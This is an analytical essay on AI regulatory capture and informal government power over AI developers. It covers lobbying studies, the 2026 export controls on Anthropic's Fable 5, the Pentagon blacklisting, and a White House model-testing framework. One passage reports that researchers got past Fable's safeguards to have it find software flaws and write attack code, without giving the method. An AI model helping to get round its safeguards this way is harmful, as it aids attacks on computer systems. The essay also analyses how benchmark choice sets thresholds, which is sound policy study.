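A developer might publish a voluntary safety policy, as Anthropic did in 2023, listing the dangers it considers serious and the tests it will run for them. A legislator who wants to regulate AI might then borrow the company's categories for a first draft, because few other documents are as detailed. The debate would move to which tests to use and what scores should cause concern, and companies have most of the data on these questions. A former congressional staffer compared such debates to arguing with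 the military about its own statistics, where "it feels like you're just losing". Groups worried about surveillance or jobs may find their concerns left out of the draft.

Developers can weaken rules more easily when they withhold information. Interviewees pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies select flattering examples of how people use AI. This makes an agency less likely to discover the truth and deprives critics of the facts they need to write a competing draft.

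The same former staffer suspected that large companies may want the law to match what they already do. They would avoid spending more on compliance, while their competitors would have to catch up. Such a law could be too weak to restrain the leaders and still be a barrier to everyone else, so both worries about capture can apply to the same rule.

None of this makes a voluntary policy a bad source of ideas, and Wei and colleagues say plainly that agenda-setting is not always harmful.

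### How research funding shapes who gets consulted

Research on the largest models needs computing power that universities mostly lack. A company can supply it, along with grants, PhD funding or a part-time job. The researcher stays free to publish, but the projects that go ahead tend to be those that interest the company.

The company can support academics who already agree with it, so it doesn't have to change anyone's mind. It can offer them professorships, seats on advisory boards or money to free them from teaching, which gives them more time to write and more chances to be noticed.

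Suppose 100 researchers study AI policy, and half favour strict rules while half favour light ones. Companies fund 30 of the researchers who favour light rules and 10 of those who favour strict rules. Funded researchers publish three papers a year and the rest publish one, so the light-rules group writes 110 papers a year and the strict-rules group writes 70. An official who picks advisers in proportion to their publications will choose 61% of them from the light-rules group, even though opinion is evenly divided and nobody has written anything false.

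Newspapers can add to the imbalance, because an official who looks for experts in the press will mostly find company staff. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of AI coverage in the *New York Times* in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society.

An official who refused to consult anyone with industry ties might have few people left to ask. One of Wei's interviewees recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large percentage had. The anecdote shows how common the ties are, and that they don't reliably stop people from criticising the industry. There is much less evidence for the last step, that skewed advice leads to a weaker rule.

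### A hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues wanted a full list of the ways in which companies influence AI regulation. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the team read earlier work on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. They drafted a taxonomy, tried it on 25 articles drawn at random from 100 that the experts had collected, and revised it. They then applied it to 75 Reuters articles and revised it again. The final version has 27 mechanisms in five categories:

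- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political donations;
- conflicting involvement, such as the revolving door and officials who own shares in companies they oversee;
- market influence, such as industry groups that set standards without outsiders;
- elusion of law, which includes ignoring laws, misinterpreting them and retaliating against whistleblowers;
- epistemic and discourse influence, which includes funding research, exaggerating what AI can do, playing down its harms and governments' adoption of the industry's framing.

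The Reuters articles came from three periods: the British AI summit and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act (October 2023 to February 2024), the Seoul summit (April to June 2024) and the Paris summit (January to March 2025). The team narrowed 24,629 Google News results to 181 relevant Reuters articles, then sampled 75. The first 25 of the study's 100 articles came from the experts' own collection, although the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 as coming from around these events.

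The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the experts' articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. Eleven Reuters articles contained none. The most common category was epistemic and discourse influence, followed by elusion of law. The latter consisted mostly of breaches or contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Articles from the Paris period averaged about three mechanisms each, up from about two in the earlier periods.

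Almost half of the articles also contained an argument that, in the researchers' view, served to justify capture. The most common argument, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Other arguments concerned the national interest or, in 12 articles, competitiveness. In eight of those 12, officials also repeated the industry's framing.

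### How much the counts can bear

Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable way to build a taxonomy, but a different pair of readers could easily have reached a total quite different from 249.

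The choice of articles matters even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, so these figures mostly reflect what each set of articles was about rather than how common lobbying is. Reporters rarely see lobbying and prefer to cover conflict, so a company that privately gives an official accurate advice doesn't make the news. The team also selected Reuters headlines using words that included "antitrust" and the names of large technology companies, which may help explain why alleged lawbreaking appeared so often.

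Some of the categories are too broad to establish capture. A company that breaches copyright has broken the law, but it hasn't necessarily influenced the people who enforce it. Calling "regulation stifles innovation" a justification for capture assumes that the regulation was worth having. Some regulations do stifle innovation, and companies can legitimately object to them.

The experts Wei interviewed could describe private meetings that no newspaper covered, but they were giving opinions, and the sample was neither random nor large. Both studies found that companies put great effort into framing the debate. Their agreement offers some corroboration, but less than it seems to, because Birhane and colleagues drew on Wei's earlier study in their literature review.

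Carpenter and Moss compare a claim of capture to a murder inquiry in which witnesses saw the victim and his son quarrelling days before the death. The quarrel is a good reason to investigate the son, but not to convict him. Their three-step standard shows how much of the case for capture each study establishes.

| Step | Wei and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A definite account of the public interest | Partly: 15 of 17 interviews mentioned preventing harm, but experts named 14 different goals | Partly: the study appeals to safety, health and rights without saying which rules would best serve them |
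| A shift in policy away from it | No | No |
| Industry intended the shift and plausibly caused part of it | Intent and action only, from testimony | Action and sometimes intent, from news reports |

Neither study claims to meet the whole standard. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms affected regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a much stronger conclusion than a count of attempts can support.

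Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026), two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, came closer to the second step by comparing the EU's proposals for looser digital rules with technology companies' lobbying positions. But any resemblance could mean either that the companies persuaded the Commission or that the Commission already agreed with them.

Corrosive capture is especially hard to prove when it prevents a law from being passed. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the intent of existing statutes as a measure of the public interest. That measure is available in Europe, where officials could depart from the AI Act, but Congress has passed no equivalent. Successful corrosion could explain the absence of a federal law, and so could a divided legislature and a hostile president. Carpenter and Moss similarly argue that when rules survive unchanged, the filibuster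 or the presidential veto may be more responsible than industry.

### Meetings, money and public comments

Other evidence measures contact between companies and officials more directly. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) reports that business groups accounted for 84% of the 2025 meetings held by 13 European commissioners involved in simplifying EU rules, and civil society for 7.8%. EEB's *Open Letter Pro regulation Declaration* (2026) reports a smaller gap for commissioners' staff, with 69% of meetings held with companies or business associations and 16% with non-governmental organisations. Even an honest regulator would meet regulated firms more often than anyone else, but the commissioners' ratio of more than ten to one leaves officials little chance to hear objections.

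AI companies are also spending more on lobbying. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.2 million on US lobbying, Anthropic $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million, all company records, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links the industry-wide increase to the prospect of tighter regulation. Companies spend more when they have more to lose, so record spending could precede either a weak law or a strong one.

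*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies use public comments to gain an advantage in technical information. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 American federal consultations and counted the sources each cited. At equal length, university comments cited 2.4 times as many sources as business comments, and civil-society comments 2.3 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone give companies control over what regulators know.

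This is useful evidence against one channel, and it fits with the fact that only one interviewee mentioned information overload. But comparing comments of equal length doesn't show whether companies send more material in total, and the researchers left out reports attached as supplements. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, also cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, so firms may be leaving the detailed work to them.

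Tran and colleagues describe an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. But they also review research finding that well-funded commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Neither finding is specific to AI.

### The knowledge regulators need

A regulator that kept companies at a distance would lose much of the information it needs. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. One interviewee described a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress helpful information, mixed with points that suited their employer.

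It can be hard to tell help from capture. Companies sometimes pay for technical experts to work in government, and the former congressional staffer thought that more of this expertise made offices less likely to support the most extreme regulation. Whether people see this as competence or capture will depend on whether they think such regulation is reckless or necessary.

The argument from expertise is much stronger for facts than for decisions about acceptable risk. A developer knows better than anyone how often its safeguards fail, but that gives it no special authority to decide how many failures the public should accept. For instance, Mother Jones reported that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or do damage worth over $1 billion. Engineers can help estimate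 whether a model meets that threshold, but they have no better claim than anyone else to decide where it should be set.

### Getting the knowledge without the influence

Most of the remedies Wei and colleagues propose would give officials sources of information besides the companies. They want more technical staff in government, full funding for NIST, and independent money and computing power for academics and auditors. They also want civil-society groups to join the process before anyone drafts a law, and reporting requirements that let officials check what companies tell them. They further recommend disclosure of lobbying contacts and tighter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government.

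Limits on the jobs staff can take after leaving an agency could deter the experts agencies most need, and wider consultation takes time while the technology keeps changing. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure would be enough by itself, and many saw no targeted remedy for cultural capture.

Birhane and colleagues look to tobacco control, where reformers want to keep public bodies separate from the industry and set binding rules for any contact between them. Rules for contact would transfer well to AI, but separation would be harder because an agency can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. A health ministry can learn that smoking causes cancer without a tobacco company's help.

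Carpenter has also supported a proposal by Senator Sheldon Whitehouse to have inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American federal agencies, investigate capture. Although he worries that they are already too busy, they have investigative powers that academics and reporters lack, and could trace a change in a rule back to the company that asked for it.

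## The view that closeness gives governments unchecked power over developers

Some lawyers, libertarians and developers worry less about regulatory capture, in which companies influence officials, than about officials' influence over companies. A developer that works closely with the government shows officials its unreleased models, sells to federal agencies and needs goodwill for its next launch. If no statute limits what officials can ask for in return, they can reward or punish the company without publishing a reason or answering to a court. Several American decisions in 2026 fit this description, though some fit more loosely than critics suggest.

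### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

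Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later traced the concern to Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same attack code. If so, the order denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government had published no evidence to compare them with.

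The order stopped automated work halfway through tasks and made companies rush to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban. They said it had taken the best models away from the people defending computer systems.

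On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to some models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its research.

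These promises may well improve safety, but outsiders can't tell which of them, if any, the government required before lifting the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Trump had rejected mandatory approval in an executive order only ten days before the controls began.

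### A limited release for GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices pressed OpenAI for a phased release of GPT-5.6. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Altman told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The preview began on 26 June with around 20 partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. CAISI did more testing, company experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model widely in July.

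Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Because OpenAI had agreed to a request, it had no order to appeal.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear caused by the shutdown can't be the only reason OpenAI agreed.

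### Why a voluntary request can be hard to refuse

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a threat behind such agreements. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato calls this "jawboning", or using the threat of punishment to get a company to agree to something. It makes the same complaint about developers' voluntary commitments to the White House, since companies may have feared the consequences of refusing.

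Suppose officials ask a developer to limit a release, which would lose it $50 million in sales, and refusing carries a 10% chance of a shutdown that would cost $1 billion. The expected cost of refusing is $100 million, so the company agrees, even if it thinks the request is pointless. Officials never have to carry out the threat or even state it. Anthropic had more to lose than most developers because it was preparing to sell shares, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could interfere with the sale.

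An ordinary law with fines also works by threat. But a company can read the law beforehand and see what would break it, whereas a demand to "cooperate" could mean almost anything.

In an earlier post, the Cato Institute measured the June order against four principles of the rule of law:

- *Publicity* means that people can know the rules. Anthropic announced the order before the government did.
- *Prospectivity* means that people can adjust their behaviour in advance. Hardly anyone had expected export controls on a model already on sale.
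- *Legality* means that officials act only where they have clear authority. Lawyers doubted that export rules written for transfers of information between known parties could sensibly cover a chatbot.
- *Generality* means treating like cases alike. Other developers sold models with advanced hacking abilities but received no such order.

Generality is the most damaging of these for the government. An agency can justify surprise and secrecy in an emergency, but if the capability was dangerous, it was also dangerous in a rival's model. The government could reply that Fable was more capable overall, but it has not published the comparison that would make this a good answer.

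People who dislike Anthropic's politics also objected. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, critics of heavy AI regulation, warned that unexplained controls would make companies delay new models, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*.

### The Pentagon's designation and the courts

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began earlier in the year. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. The Pentagon relied on two statutes for the designation, which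 Anthropic challenged in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked government action against Anthropic |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to pause the designation under the other statute |
| Late August | Federal district court, California | Found the designation before it to be unconstitutional retaliation for speech |
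| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

In April the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI, as quoted in *US court refuses to stay Pentagon's 'supply-chain risk' blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In September the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic asked in October for the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

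MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had argued its loss in California was irrelevant because the two designations were separate actions under different statutes. This may be legally correct, but it means that a company can prove retaliation in court over one designation and remain blacklisted under the other.

At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyers argued that the military could stop buying Claude if it didn't meet the military's needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Unlike other customers, a government can also label a supplier a national security risk. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was meanwhile using versions of Mythos under a special exemption, according to Defense One (2026).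 The NSA's use makes the label look less like a judgement about security, although an agency might reasonably trust a model to find software flaws and not trust it in a weapon.

Cato's claim that a company cannot turn to the courts is too strong, since Anthropic did so and won in one of them. But litigation is slow. The appeals court took more than five months after its first order to rule on the designation, while the June controls lasted 18 days. Export controls are also unusually hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind them, exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from ordinary judicial review, though a company can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional.

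### The free-speech objection

Cato worries more that a president could use the same powers to punish speech. People write, argue and learn with AI models, so a government that can withdraw a model without giving reasons could withdraw one for being "too woke" or for spreading what officials consider misinformation. Cato notes that the Federal Trade Commission already intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias a deceptive practice. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies to punish or suppress speech, but anyone challenging the government must still prove the coercion.

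The objection is strongest in the Pentagon case. Anthropic had publicly stated limits on what its model should do, and the government punished it soon afterwards. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and McSherry (2026) argue in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that the government's purpose was to punish Anthropic. However, the appeals court said in April that Anthropic had not shown that the dispute had chilled its speech, according to MeriTalk. Amodei's later essays, which openly disagree with the president, are consistent with that finding. But a more cautious company might have kept quiet, leaving no statement for a court to examine.

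The objection is weaker against the June controls because the government's apparent concern was hacking, and a rule against helping people break into computers isn't aimed at anyone's opinions. But a judge looking for a hidden motive needs a stated reason to test, and the order didn't give one. Requiring written reasons would protect speech even if the courts never decided how far the First Amendment covers AI models.

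### The pause in cryptography research

Secrecy is much easier to defend in the most recent case. OpenAI and Anthropic were each testing unreleased models when they discovered flaws in mathematics that secures internet traffic. The companies told the government, and the NSA asked them to confine such research to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency, according to heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

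The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report of 6 December, says Google had paused too, effectively stopping its work in November. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The public first heard of a pause on 30 November.

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They didn't mention any request to pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which is an argument against what they had reportedly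 agreed to do.

Publishing the details before banks and websites had changed their systems would have helped attackers. The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also confirmed that the discovery existed and was valid, so the concern didn't rest on the NSA's word alone. But the secrecy has drawbacks for people who depend on the older cryptography. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained of having to base security decisions on "whisper networks".

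The mathematics needs to stay secret for a while, but the law that gives the government authority over the researchers can be public. It could specify who may order a pause, how long it lasts and which judge reviews it, without revealing anything about the flaw. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already reviews surveillance applications in secret, although critics complain that it rejects very few.

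Reuters reports that the NSA is now considering more formal rules, which could require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial models can do in this area and let the agency see important findings first. Even if published rules were stricter than the requests, companies would at least know what was required of them.

### Regulation by the president

Regulating by request and emergency order has become more common well beyond AI. In *Presidential Regulation*, Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) apply the title phrase to cases where a president uses his own powers to regulate the economy in ways Congress did not explicitly contemplate. An agency making an ordinary rule usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and defend the result in court. The president is exempt from the statute that imposes these steps, and judges defer to him more, especially on foreign affairs and national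 security.

One of their examples is President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defence, to regulate AI developers. So the practice did not begin with Trump, and a change of president wouldn't necessarily end it. They blame the practice on gridlock in Congress, broader theories of presidential power, judges' deference on foreign affairs, and the Supreme Court making ambitious agency rules harder to defend. If they are right, attempts to restrain regulators have led the government to do some of its regulating by less restrained means.

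Meyer and Sitaraman consider the results less transparent, less accountable and less stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules. They argue, in a passage quoted in Jotwell's review of their article, that the president decides "which domestic constituencies to favor". Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this account to the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. It fits the June cases imperfectly, because the Commerce Department issued the order against Anthropic, while the limits on OpenAI were based on a request. Still, neither case involved a published draft, a public hearing or a decision with stated reasons.

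### The government's defence

Officials can reply that they had to act quickly using existing laws. The government had been testing Mythos since April, and the model's hacking ability had alarmed officials. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, drawing on The Economist, reports that Mythos 5 penetrated NSA systems in controlled tests. It also cites unofficial sources who say the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem and disable the model temporarily, and that the company refused. If so, the government tried persuasion before it issued the order. Officials can also reverse a mistaken withdrawal, unlike an attack on a power grid.

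A year-long rule-making process would be useless in such an emergency. This argument supports a power to act first, as long as an explanation follows soon afterwards, perhaps within a few days. It also assumes that withdrawing a model reduces the danger, which isn't obvious if attackers have good substitutes and defenders lose their best tool.

Congress deserves some of the blame for the lack of a better process. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act for public comment two days after Trump's June order, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*. Officials worried about Fable the following week could not use a draft bill. But the administration has done little to fill the gap. Its legislative proposal in March would mostly have overridden state AI laws without creating much federal oversight, as Tech Policy Press points out.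 Trump also opposes binding rules, so officials can't easily use the absence of a law as an excuse.

### A clearer law, and the companies that gain without one

People can hold this view without wanting less regulation. In its June protest, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair statutory process. Cato, which is usually wary of regulation, also asked Congress for a framework. The two would probably disagree about how strict the law should be, but both want officials to follow rules set in advance.

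Export controls and the supply-chain designation already rest on statutes, but those statutes leave officials a great deal of discretion, so passing a statute isn't enough. A better law might let an agency suspend a model for 14 days on specified grounds, but require it to give written reasons within three days and persuade a judge before extending the suspension. It would also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike.

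Anthropic's leaked draft bill includes a requirement for a judge's approval. After the events of June, a company could want that protection without wanting to escape oversight. The draft's very high threshold of harm is harder to excuse, since a judge can prevent arbitrary decisions even when the threshold is lower.

OpenAI has raised the separate question of which agency should be in charge. The White House had given the NSA the job of evaluating risks, but OpenAI's June blueprint preferred CAISI, a civilian body, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Civilian control would make it easier to publish decisions, but the White House could still tell CAISI to keep them private, as it did when it paused the agency's reports.

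Informal power also affects competition. Rivals could win Anthropic's customers while Fable was unavailable, whether or not their models were safer. The first 20 or so partners allowed to use GPT-5.6 had a tool that their competitors could not buy. A large developer can try to regain favour by offering the government staff and computing power, as Anthropic did, but a start-up has much less to offer. Favoured firms can therefore gain the kind of advantage they would get from entry-barrier capture, while their rivals have no rule to challenge.

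It also gives companies a strong reason to cultivate officials and avoid criticising them. Different parts of the same administration can also treat a company differently. In late June, an administration source told Axios that Anthropic "has worked positively with the government", while the Pentagon still officially considered the company a supply-chain risk.

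## Does shared testing shape what governments regulate?

Officials tend to regulate what they can measure, so a developer that helps a government build its tests may not need to lobby against a rule later. If every available test is for hacking, a rule based on those tests will cover only hacking, even if nobody has argued that other dangers are unimportant.

That worry is too broad to check as it stands, but it contains four narrower claims:

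- shared tests decide which risks count;
- the choice of test decides where thresholds fall;
- developers see the rules and results while the public does not;
- officials who depend on developers' goodwill avoid asking for things the developers would refuse.

The best American evidence is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It made voluntary testing a formal part of federal policy, and outsiders can compare it with a leaked draft to see some of what changed.

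### What the order set up

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design the voluntary framework for government access "with AI developers", so developers had an official role in designing the review of their own models. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, and would help the government choose the "trusted partners" that got early access.

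The clause against mandatory licensing, section 3(c), covers only that section of the order, so it didn't prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a classified benchmark is set without the public comment that usually precedes a federal standard, and that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so only those they choose could learn the threshold and dispute it.

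### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign a very similar order on 21 May. Lennett compared the two texts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), as did the lobbying firm BGR Group.

| | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |
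| Consulting the Commerce Department | Through the director of NIST | Through the Commerce Secretary, then the director of NIST |

According to BGR, some industry officials had wanted only 14 days.

The leading developers knew about the plan early. White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on it by the start of May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, briefed a group including OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Reflection AI on 19 May.

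Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks each spoke to Trump between the evening of 20 May and the following morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he had disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. One of Axios' sources explained the cancellation by saying that he "just hates regulation".

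WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* has the fullest account of the next twelve days. AI companies and Sacks had warned that a 90-day review was too burdensome. But executives at several of the largest companies told officials that the models were getting more powerful and the White House could not put off an order forever. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, worked to revive the order. They met on 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone, and Trump approved the order that night because he felt there was "enough industry buy-in" for a 30-day review.

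These accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources, some of whom wanted credit. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. It also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for the clause against licensing. But *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the May draft was already voluntary and already contained that clause. Sacks may have prevented a tougher order or influenced the text before May, but the only major concession visible between the two drafts is the 60 days.

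The companies were also divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary system. They had been giving the government's testers access to their models since 2024, longer than any other developer. Musk's xAI had signed its agreement with CAISI only about two weeks before he spoke to Trump. So the two companies with the longest history of shared testing supported the order, and the pressure against it came from elsewhere. This counts against the view that developers use shared testing to weaken rules. But it is what someone worried about entry barriers would expect, since a company used to government tests has less to fear from a system built around them.

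There may have been a good reason to shorten the review. Frazier and Rozenshtein wondered whether CAISI had the staff for a 90-day window, and cited a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, officials would have about six models under review at once if every review took the full 90 days. A 30-day limit would reduce that to two, and a 14-day limit to about one. A small office might be able to review two models well at the same time, but not six. No published document shows that anyone in the White House made this calculation.

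### Which dangers and which stage

The signed order's benchmark covers hacking and leaves out biological weapons, nuclear weapons and loss of control. Government testers had already worked with developers on some of these risks. For instance, the National Nuclear Security Administration had spent a year testing Claude, and AISI had tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. If the choice of risks had depended on which tests were available, the order would probably have covered more of them.

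A better explanation is that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials that spring with its ability to find software flaws. Anthropic still had some influence, since it chose to announce what Mythos could do and to restrict its release. But that influence came through the announcement and didn't require a shared test.

Existing testing seems to have had more effect on how the review works. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the draft order as largely an extension of CAISI's agreements, with a coordinating body added. Semafor reported in August that people expected the finished framework to mirror evaluations already under way. CAISI's agreements centre on testing models around their release, and Axios reported that officials told companies in August to submit models as close to release as possible.

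A review that starts when a model is nearly ready would come too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face break-in. The framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days the government has it, which could reduce the danger from internal use, but only for that period.

Developers had reasons to want reviews to take place late in development. Testing a nearly finished model interferes less with research than inspecting training does, and early versions change too quickly for some tests to be worth running. Those reasons also make sense for a small testing office, so the timing of the review is much stronger evidence that officials built on what they had than that companies steered them there.

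### How the choice of test sets the threshold

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much can depend on which test a regulator picks.

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached it in none of the tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

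The other test, The Last Ones, simulated a company network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps from the first break-in to the end, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

A law covering any model that could achieve arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench would exempt Kimi K3, but a law covering any model that had completed The Last Ones at least once would include it. Both rules sound like reasonable definitions of a dangerous hacking model, and a legislator without technical staff might not notice that they cover different models. A developer that knew its own scores would notice, and could recommend the test that exempts its model without saying anything false.

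Small samples make the choice harder. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rule covered any model that succeeded once, a weak model could be covered by chance, and a developer could stay exempt by stopping after a few failures. The rule would therefore have to fix the number of attempts and the computing power allowed in each.

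The White House framework avoids these problems because it barely defines which models it covers. Axios' sources said in August that it covered closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but didn't clearly define either term. By September a source had summarised the definition for Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". If that is accurate, a developer can largely decide whether its own model qualifies, which gives it more control over coverage than a slanted benchmark would. The NSA's threshold may be more precise, but the public can't check because it is classified.

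### The framework that companies have read

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft framework before the deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies returned the draft with marked-up changes. On 4 August officials presented the final version to a group that also included Meta and Nvidia, but didn't let anyone scan or photograph it.

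The White House had no plans to publish the framework, even though the order classified only the benchmark and the threshold. An official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

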